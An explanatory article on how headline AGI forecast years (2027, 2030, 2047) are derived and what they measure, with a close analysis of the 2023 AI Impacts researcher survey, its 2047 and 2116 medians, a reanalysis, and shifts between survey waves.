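# Headline AGI dates and what they measure: comparing surveys, forecasting platforms and executives

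## What a forecast year says and what it leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, but the field has no agreed definition. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have still predicted when it will arrive, and three dates are cited often. The year 2047 comes from an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). A date around 2030 usually comes from Metaculus, a website whose users forecast future events. The year 2027 comes from executives such as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and from the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025).

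The dates span twenty years, partly because people disagree about when the same event will happen and partly because they answered different questions. Even two people who have the same event in mind can give the same year and hold quite different beliefs about it.

### The curve behind the year

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many years. Adding up the yearly chances from the present onward gives a curve that rises over time and levels off at the chance that the event ever happens, and a headline date is only one point on that curve.

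Suppose an invented forecaster settles on some fixed definition of AGI and gives these chances:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 10% | 39% |
| 2030 | 8% | 47% |
| 2031 | 6% | 53% |
| 2032 to 2068 | 1% each year | 90% by the end of 2068 |
| Never | 10% | |

The modal year is the single most likely year, here 2027, though the forecast gives only a 15% chance that AGI arrives that year. The median year is the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The cumulative chance is 47% by the end of 2030 and 53% by the end of 2031, so the median year is 2031. The median is later than the mode because the chances are concentrated in the early years and then decline over decades.

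Other percentiles work like the median, but with a different threshold. The 25th percentile is the year by which the chance reaches 25%. In the table, that is 2028, and the 75th percentile is 2053. Forecasters often report the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile as an "80% interval", which here runs from 2027 to 2068.

Koby Lewis points out in *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* (2026) that a forecast has no finite mean, or average, date if it gives some chance to AGI never arriving, because "never" cannot be averaged with a calendar year. The mean over only the cases where AGI does arrive is about 2037 for the table. Lewis guesses that most people who mention a "two-year timeline" are referring to the median, since Metaculus and the large surveys report medians, but in conversation some speakers may have no particular statistic in mind.

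So the years 2027, 2031 and 2037 can all summarize one person's view of one event at one moment. Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, discusses an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had published a probability curve for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the problem Ord identified remains. Someone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, when the forecaster sees a 10% chance that it takes less than one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than twenty-five. Ord would rather tell a policymaker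 "no idea when it will happen", though he concedes that this understates how much information the curve contains. Giving the 10th and 90th percentiles along with the median would preserve more of that information.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, defines modal year and median date as above in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

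Everyday wording makes it harder to tell which point a speaker has in mind. Ord quotes Amodei's January 2025 statement that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". That could mean a chance above one half, or it could mean only that no other pair of years is more likely. In the invented table, the most likely pair, 2027 and 2028, has a combined chance of only 29%.

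The word "could" is misleading in a similar way. According to the same table, AGI could well arrive by the end of 2028 but probably won't. Forethought's essay attributes a substantial part of the public argument about AGI dates to this distinction, though Ord doesn't measure how large a part. In Ord's account, people who worry about early arrival, or hope for it, talk about the near years because so much would follow, while cautious people talk about where most of the probability lies. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "Forecasting 'could' instead of 'will'" among fourteen habitual mistakes, alongside throwing away the error bars.

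A headline year depends on which probability is reported. The 2047 date is the median of an aggregate forecast. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, made the forecast by fitting a probability curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaging the curves. The averaged curve also gives a 10% chance by 2027. Todd (2025) reports in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* that Metaculus forecasters gave 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031. A journalist could have accurately quoted "2027" from either source.

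One remedy is to compare all the forecasts at the same percentile. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a version of Todd's review published by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, has a table showing the year in which each of several groups reaches a 25% chance. For AI company leaders, as of January 2025, that year is 2026. Using the same percentile makes the dates easier to compare, but it doesn't resolve differences in the events being forecast. The table lists "Unclear definition" as a weakness of the company leaders' date.

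### Dates that depend on an assumption

A conditional forecast holds only if a stated assumption is true. The simplest assumption is that the event happens at all. Removing the 10% for "never" from the invented table leaves 90 points of probability. The 47 points that fall before the end of 2030 then make up 52% of the total, and the median moves from 2031 to 2030.

A median date that assumes AGI will arrive is earlier than the date by which AGI is more likely than not. A gap of one year hardly matters, but the gap grows with the chance of "never", especially when the curve is flat. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a conditional date of this kind, from a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert put an 80% chance on most panelists agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they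 do, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to two separate questions need not come from the same people. 2050 is therefore a few years too early as the date when the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not.

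Forecasts also rest on assumptions about world events. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes a large war, for instance. In the most recent forecast of 2027, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive that year, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". How much that clause matters depends on how probable a slowdown is. Someone who gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a one in three chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, has an overall chance of 40%. The same view of the technology therefore makes arrival in 2027 likely if a slowdown is ruled out, but unlikely overall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's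 No Time* that companies or governments may yet act together to limit the pace, and that the dates would then move later.

### One forecaster, three dates

The largest differences come from the milestone, that is, the event whose date is forecast. Consider a second invented forecaster, who holds these three medians on the same afternoon:

- 2027 for AI that takes over AI research from people
- 2031 for AI that passes a fixed set of tests
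- 2047 for AI that can do every job

She thinks AI research will be automated first because the work happens on computers, where companies can try things quickly and have strong reasons to. One of her tests requires a robot to assemble a complicated object, and she expects robots to lag by a few years. "Every job" is a much harder condition because machines must match people even in the last occupation to be automated, which might be surgery or wiring an old house.

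The expert's answers are consistent with one another. They have to meet only one logical constraint. An AI that can do every job can do an AI researcher's job, so "every job" cannot be more likely than AI research by any given year, and its median cannot come earlier. She would contradict herself if she gave two different medians for the same milestone at the same time and under the same assumptions. But three reporters who each asked her a different question could report that an expert expects AGI in 2027, 2031 and 2047, respectively.

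Her dates are consistent but not necessarily right, and many people would object to the twenty-year gap because an AI that does AI research can help build better AI. Mowshowitz expects that such a system would quickly lead to one that can do all digital work. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, barely later than their date for the automated researcher. Someone who shares that view would move the forecaster's first and last dates closer together, at least for desk jobs. Ord is more doubtful. In Wiblin's interview, he compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who would still have to start in an entry-level job, and he estimates that it would take six months to twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the occupation. The gap between milestones is therefore itself a forecast, and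 a reader who sees only one date cannot tell when its author expects the other milestones.

People who discuss their "timelines" may be forecasting any of more than three events. Mowshowitz lists six, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

### The facts that a date needs

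Anyone who wants to read a forecast year, or compare it with another, has to know six things:

- which milestone the year refers to
- who answered
- how the question asked for the answer
- which point on the curve the year marks
- what the forecaster assumed
- when the forecaster answered

Who the respondents are matters because each group knows different things. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and caution that these experts in AI research may lack general forecasting skill. People with strong forecasting records earned them by predicting current events a short way ahead, and 80,000 Hours doubts that this skill necessarily carries over to something distant and without precedent. 80,000 Hours also credits company leaders with the best view of the next generation of systems.

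The way a question is asked can change the forecast. In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the other half estimated its chances by fixed years. Grace and colleagues found that the median was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second, though the milestone was worded identically. That gap is as large as many of the disagreements between groups that make the news.

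Forecasts also go out of date. The survey behind the 2047 date took place in October 2023, but its journal version came out in October 2025, so a reader who goes by the publication date will be two years off. Individual forecasters can change their estimates substantially in less time than that. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median for AGI of 2060 in 2021. According to the AI Futures Project's own record, his median fell to 2031 in April 2025 and moved back out to 2035 by January 2026. Ten months later, he and his colleagues published the update that gave even or near-even odds that all white-collar work would be automated before 2028.

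Some published dates omit most of the items on the list. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming twelve months with the words "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. The report has a named author and a publication date, 8 October 2026, but it gives no probability for the prediction, so readers can't tell whether Benaich thinks the chance is 30% or 90%. It also gives no definition of AGI, so supporters and critics will both be able to claim at the end of 2027 that they were right. These omissions are odd because the report publicly grades its own past predictions (two right, five partly right and three wrong for the previous year) and holds that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them.

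## The 2047 median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 2047 date comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The survey also produced a date of 2116 for a milestone that sounds almost identical. AI Impacts calculated both dates from answers to differently worded questions, and other defensible calculations from the same answers give 2040, 2057 or 2073.

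### Who answered

AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues report that the group collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. That response rate is normal for a mailing of this size, but the people who did not respond may hold different views.

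AI Impacts tried to make it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their opinions, so the invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot described in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it offered $50 to one random set of 1,003 addresses and nothing to another set of the same size. The paid set responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone. Payment helps to bring in people with no particular interest in the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but also means that few of the respondents whose answers produced the 2047 date had thought about the question at length.

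Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which was the largest difference. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Forecasts did not differ significantly by citation count, but respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than the rest. A higher response rate in Asia would therefore have made the median earlier than 2047, though probably by less than a year, because the shortfall was small.

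### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). None gave a date for "AGI". HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

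Both definitions excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A hospital that keeps its human surgeons because patients prefer them, or because the law requires it, would not delay either milestone. So 2047 is not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs. HLMI is also harder to achieve than AGI in the loose sense of roughly human-level ability at most tasks. As Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, the HLMI definition covers every task, including physical ones, and the machine has to be cheaper as well as better.

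The 1,714 usable answers about HLMI gave an aggregate forecast with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 usable answers about FAOL gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

These two forecasts are in the wrong order. A machine that outperforms people at every task can also do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. The FAOL definition itself refers to an occupation as "the task". FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and its median year should be no later. In the survey, its median was 69 years later. A difference between the two groups of respondents is unlikely to explain this, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Chance is also unlikely, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys had gaps of more than sixty years too.

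### Possible reasons for the 69-year gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They say that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, it would seem to be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording. But the two blocks of questions also differed in other ways. Grace and colleagues discuss four possible causes in their preprint and leave two of them out of the later journal version.

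One possible explanation is that AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting FAOL. Respondents who expect a great war or a collapse of research would therefore give later dates for FAOL. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reads a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051 off the published forecast, while the chance of HLMI by that year is above 50%. If the two milestones are the same and this instruction is the only difference, the chance of avoiding disruption is at most 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. Respondents would then have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to stop AI progress before 2051. Some may believe that, but a typical AI researcher is unlikely to, and the explanation also requires most respondents to have noticed that the instruction was missing for FAOL.

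The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL. People who got the HLMI question did not have to think of the hardest task.

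This probably had some effect, but the dates are already late in the answers about individual occupations, which come before the question about all labor. In the aggregate forecasts, surgeons and AI researchers both become automatable after 2047, the year by which other respondents expected machines to be able to do every task (HLMI). The contrast is sharpest for AI research. AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks, including carrying out a machine learning study and writing it up well enough for a leading conference, and the forecast for that task was 19 years, or 2042.

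The late date for AI research also counts against the suggestion that respondents included physical work when they thought about occupations but left it out when they thought about tasks. If slow progress in robotics explained the gap, desk jobs like AI research should have early dates. The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated are further evidence against it. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own work, but they were not thinking mainly of manual work.

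The preprint also suggests that respondents ignored the instruction and estimated when AI would be adopted in every job. "Full automation of labor" does sound like a change in the labor market. Mowshowitz thinks the gap would make sense if respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job, and would like AI Impacts to ask about this directly. The existing answers don't show whether respondents were thinking of adoption.

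The pattern for AI research suggests a simpler possibility, though this is conjecture. Respondents may picture a "task" as a short, well-specified piece of work, such as one paper on a given question, and an "occupation" as everything a person does over years, including choosing the questions. They would then read "every task" as a long list of small things, which is an easier milestone than the definition implies.

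Grace and colleagues have a third estimate, which is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. They asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Projecting each area forward at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for 2047, because half of all research areas could reach human level while many tasks remain out of reach, and Grace and colleagues say no particular share of areas corresponds to human-level AI in general.

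### Two ways to ask for the same curve

Half of the respondents named years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities question), and half gave probabilities for given years (the fixed-years question). AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, and each person got the same one throughout the survey. With either form, respondents give three points on the same curve of probability over time, so someone with a settled view should give consistent answers whichever form they get.

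Adamczewski published a summary of the raw replies. These are the answers about HLMI to the fixed-probabilities question:

| Chance of HLMI | Median reply | Middle 70% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years (2028) | 2 to 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years (2043) | 7 to 50 years |
| 90% | 50 years (2073) | 15 to 100 years |

And these are the answers to the fixed-years question:

| Time from the survey | Median reply | Middle 70% of replies |
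|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2033) | 10% | 0 to 50% |
| 20 years (2043) | 30% | 4 to 75% |
| 40 years (2063) | 50% | 10 to 95% |

The median reply reaches 50% in 2043 in the first table and in 2063 in the second, which uses a different form of question. In the second table, the median chance by 2043 is 30%.

The same thing happened throughout the survey. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-years reply was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. About 85% of people who got the fixed-probabilities question gave an earlier date for a 50% chance.

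Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. One can imagine reasons to distrust each of them. A question that asks when the chance will reach 90% takes for granted that it will, and some respondents may simply have picked three round numbers of years. A question about 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that these are sensible dates to consider, and a cautious person may spread low, middling and high answers across them. (The last date should have been 50 years, as in the rest of the survey. AI Impacts had used 40 by mistake in an earlier wave and kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

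### From the replies to 2047

Neither table contains the year 2047, which is where the average of all the fitted curves crosses 50%.

AI Impacts first cleaned the data. It dropped answers in which the chance of HLMI fell over time, because a cumulative chance can't fall. It converted dates to numbers of years, so "2033" became "10 years", and entered "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years.

It then fitted a gamma curve, a standard type of lopsided probability curve that starts at zero, to each response. Two numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, determine each curve. The probability density at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), and the cumulative chance *F*(*t*) is the share of the area under the density up to *t*. For each respondent, the software chose the *k* and *θ* that minimized the sum of the three squared errors, (*p* − *F*(*t*))².

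For a respondent who gave the median reply to all three fixed-probabilities questions, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50, very close to the stated 10, 50 and 90%. The median fixed-years replies don't fit as well. A gamma curve that passes through 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years gives only 24% at 20 years, when the median reply was 30%. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three, so the software usually has to settle for an approximate fit.

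AI Impacts averaged the 1,714 curves year by year. For 2030, for example, it took the mean of their probabilities for HLMI by that year. Averaging the dates instead would have been useless, because a single "never" counts as 100 million years. According to Adamczewski's figures, the mean reply for when HLMI becomes 90% likely is about 457,000 years.

However, a mean of probabilities can be far from the typical reply. If five people give chances of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 83%, the mean is 20%, although four of them gave 10% or less. In the fixed-years answers, the median chance within 10 years was 10%, but the mean was 18.3%. The means for 20 and 40 years were 34.7% and 54.6%. A straight line between the last two crosses 50% after about 35 years, which is why the averaged curve for this question form reaches 50% at 34 years, although the median answer did not reach 50% until 40 years. For the fixed-probabilities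 form, the averaged curve reaches 50% at 17 years.

Counted from 2023, the medians for the two forms of question fall in 2057 and 2040. AI Impacts gave the two forms equal weight, and the combined curve crosses 50% in 2047. Using only one form would have made the headline date ten years later or seven years earlier, with the same researchers and the same milestone.

Much of the curve's probability in the first few years comes from a minority of respondents who gave HLMI at least an even chance within ten years. They made up roughly one in seven of those asked the fixed-years question. The 10% chance by 2027 therefore does not mean that most respondents gave it about 10%.

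### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the individual responses to see how much these choices matter. AI Impacts published his work and recommends it, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, to anyone interested in how to collect and present expert estimates.

Using gamma curves made little difference to the aggregate forecast, although some individual fits are terrible. One respondent put a 90% chance on a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of missing that date from one in ten to one in five thousand. But most of the fits were acceptable, and when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with a more flexible kind that passes through all three points, the aggregate forecast hardly changed.

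The method of averaging has a larger effect. Adamczewski takes the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. It is therefore lower than the mean in the early years, when a few people give high chances, and higher later, when a few people still give very low ones. The resulting curve is steeper, which makes the forecast look more certain. Adamczewski doesn't claim this curve is better, and rates his confidence in the change as "very low".

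His most consequential choice was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combine the answers. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers until both milestones had equal weight. The table compares the result with his readings of the original curves.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
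| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL is Adamczewski's reading of the result that Grace and colleagues give as 2116.)

The last row differs from the others in three ways: it combines the two milestones, uses the flexible curves and takes the median instead of the mean. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the forecast for HLMI alone, although half of its weight comes from people who gave much later dates. The earlier date results from using the median, since the flexible curves hardly change the forecast. It is not evidence that the occupation answers made researchers more confident.

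The 2843 in the FAOL row is a reason for caution about the 2116 date. Respondents who got the fixed-years form gave chances for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the last date they considered was 2073. Their median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. Their part of the forecast after 2073 is extrapolated from a fitted gamma curve, which eventually reaches 100% even for a person who thinks that some jobs can never be automated. The median fixed-probabilities reply, by contrast, put a 50% chance of FAOL at 70 years, or 2093.

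The individual answers behind the average are also split. When Adamczewski plotted the chances respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average of about 50% reflects few respondents' views. The HLMI answers are more evenly spread.

Even so, the answers vary widely. The middle 70% of respondents to the fixed-probabilities question put an even chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. In the combined forecast, the middle half of respondents gave a chance of between 1% and 60% that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and between 25% and 100% that it would be by 2103. Adamczewski found that a band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

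The narrow band around the aggregate forecast in the original charts is a 95% confidence interval. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A survey of 1,714 people can measure an average very precisely even when those people disagree widely. The respondents may not have realized how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "A lot".

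Some of the width comes from how the questions were asked, since people who got different forms gave different answers. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. Either way, a single year is a poor summary. He advises against publishing the 50% year alone and suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

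### One combined date or two

Adamczewski argues for combining the milestones because readers remember one number, and if AI Impacts doesn't supply it, they will choose the one they prefer. To see which date other researchers chose, he checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave at least one of the dates, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

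Seven articles are a small sample, but news coverage also tends to cite 2047 rather than 2116. VentureBeat's headline reported a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* described the journal version of the paper as research released that month, although the researchers had answered the survey two years earlier. The 2116 date is in the paper's abstract, one sentence after 2047, so these writers are unlikely to have missed it. Perhaps they found 2047 more plausible, or thought it would interest readers more.

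Mowshowitz defends using 2047. He thinks it makes no sense that machines could beat people at every task by then but be unable to do every job until 2116, because for most of that time AI would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the researchers were probably thinking more clearly about HLMI, the question that produced the 2047 date. He would mostly treat 2047 as their view and use 2116 only for comparison with other surveys that use similar wording.

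The two dates can't both be right, but the argument doesn't show which is wrong. The FAOL respondents had at least worked through specific jobs, including the hardest one they could think of, before they answered. If the HLMI respondents were picturing a list of small tasks, their date is for an easier milestone than the one in the definition. In that case, 2047 might be more relevant to AGI in the everyday sense, but it would not be the date for machines that can do everything. Dismissing the later answer as absurd would also discard the best evidence that the earlier one may be unreliable.

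Adamczewski responds well to the objection against combining answers to different questions by pointing out that AI Impacts already does so. Its 2047 date blends fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers that are 17 years apart. Anyone who rejects 2073 for mixing two framings should also reject 2047.

Averaging the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers is a reasonable way to combine two flawed measurements of the same curve, because both questions describe the same event in the same words and under the same assumption. But HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and only one of them assumes that science continues undisturbed, so it is hard to say what event, under what assumptions, has a 50% chance of happening by 2073. The year also depends on giving the two milestones equal weight, which nothing in the data requires. Weighting every answer equally would have moved the combined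 forecast towards HLMI.

A combined date such as 2073 would also hide the 69-year gap between the two original medians, which is better evidence of how firmly researchers hold their views than any single date. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that combining the results is an improvement, and wants the separate results to remain available. His range of 2048 to 2103 is better than 2047 alone where there is room for only one figure. But both results fit in a sentence: AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, and even odds that machines could do every job by 2116.

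## The move from 2060 to 2047 between survey waves

In the abstract of their preprint, Grace and colleagues note that 2047 is 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey they ran only a year before. PYMNTS later called this "a dramatic shift". AI researchers probably changed their minds considerably between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. But forecasts did not move steadily earlier between 2016 and 2022, and the size of the later change depends on which milestone a report quotes and how it measures the difference.

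The table gives the results of all three waves for HLMI (machines can do every task) and FAOL (machines can do every job).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

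(The 2016 counts are from before data cleaning. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 median for FAOL as 2136 in the text of the journal version and 2138 in a table.)

### Opposite directions before 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the median for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Someone who saw only the HLMI medians would have concluded that researchers had hardly changed their minds, and someone who saw only the FAOL medians that they had become much more doubtful about AI.

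At first only the HLMI result was available. When Grace announced the findings in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts had not yet analyzed the FAOL answers. Grace acknowledged that leaving them out biased the result, because FAOL had produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), last updated in May 2023, still omits them. The preprint about the 2023 survey gives the 2164 date alongside the 2116 date that replaced it.

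The 28-year rise may be due to chance. Only 97 people answered about FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The 2023 sample was much larger, but Grace and colleagues' confidence interval for the fall from 2022 to 2023 still runs from 13 to 62 years. They calculated it from the half of respondents who named years for given probabilities. The FAOL curve is also very flat. By Adamczewski's reading, the 2023 curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, so a small change in the average probability can move the median by decades.

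The 10% date for HLMI was two years later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, although the median was 14 years earlier. This is partly because the 2016 respondents had put some probability on HLMI arriving between 2017 and 2023, and it did not. Someone who had given a 10% chance by 2025 would have had to move that date back somewhat, even without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

### Dates and years remaining

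AI Impacts reported in 2022 that the forecast had "become about eight years shorter" since 2016. The median had fallen from 45 years away to 37, but the forecast date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059 (the figure AI Impacts gave for 2022 at the time). The other six years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

The predicted date of an event is a better measure of changes in opinion than the number of years remaining, though the years remaining matter to anyone who has to prepare for it. Someone who predicts 2061 in both 2016 and 2022 has not changed their mind, even though the time remaining has fallen from 45 years to 39. If they instead answer "45 years" both times, their prediction has moved from 2061 to 2067, and they have become more pessimistic.

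Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, and the time remaining fell from 37 or 38 years to 24. The two measures nearly agree because the waves were only 14 months apart. Using the current figures, the date had changed by just one year in the six years from 2016 to 2022. Describing the earlier change as "eight years shorter" and the later one as "13 years earlier" hides this difference in speed, because the first figure measures time remaining and the second measures the date. The changes then look like two stages of one trend, with the second somewhat faster.

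The current figure for 2022 is 2060 instead of 2059 because AI Impacts recalculated it. According to a footnote in the preprint, the difference comes from "small code changes and improvements to data cleaning between surveys". The footnote doesn't include how much each contributed, and it isn't in the journal version. One known change in cleaning is the treatment of the answer "never", which AI Impacts replaced with the largest number of years any other respondent had given for the 2022 survey, and with 100 million years for 2023. This change is unlikely to explain the extra year, since Grace and colleagues found that their results were insensitive to the number they chose.

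The correction is tiny compared with the range of opinion, but it is as large as the whole change in the HLMI median between 2016 and 2022. The claim that the date moved "one year earlier" in that period therefore means little. AI Impacts may not have recalculated the 2016 figure in the same way, since it still gives that year's response count from before cleaning. It is safer to say that the median stayed at about 2060.

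### Different people in each wave

AI Impacts takes a new sample of researchers for each wave (a repeated cross-section), so the results can change even if nobody changes their mind. A panel survey such as LEAP goes back to the same people, so if its answers change, at least some of them have changed their minds.

Suppose a field has 60 researchers who expect a milestone in 2070 and 40 who expect it in 2040. The median answer is 2070. A year later, 30 newcomers have joined, all of whom expect 2040. Now 70 of the 130 researchers expect 2040, so the median has fallen to 2040. Averaging the researchers' probability curves, as AI Impacts does, would produce a smaller shift.

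The samples changed between waves. The 2016 survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2022 survey both drew researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, AI Impacts and another survey team randomly divided the previous year's authors between them. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, and 738 responded (17%). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited all the authors it could find. It received almost four times as many responses, at a slightly lower response rate of 15%. The share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% to 95%.

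The added venues do not explain the earlier date. Within the 2023 sample, Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58% of the total) with people who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' median dates for HLMI differed by about three months. Their median dates for FAOL differed by about six years, which is small next to the 48-year change since 2022.

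A change in where respondents came from could not account for the whole 13-year shift either. People with a first degree from Asia, who gave earlier dates than the rest in 2023, made up about 39% of the respondents whose region Grace and colleagues recorded. Even if their share of the sample had risen from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only about 11 years, and the real change in the mix must have been far smaller.

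The many newcomers to AI at the time may also have expected HLMI sooner, but that probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between how long respondents had worked in their field and when they expected HLMI. That comparison covers only about 200 people, so it could have missed a modest difference, but probably not one large enough to move the overall median by 13 years.

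Despite these checks, the people who chose to respond in 2023 may have differed from the 2022 respondents in some way nobody measured. Asking the same people again would have settled the matter. AI Impacts did set up a "matched panel" in 2022, contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or another team's 2019 survey and repeating the questions they had answered before. Its summary of the 2022 survey describes this panel but doesn't report the panel's results.

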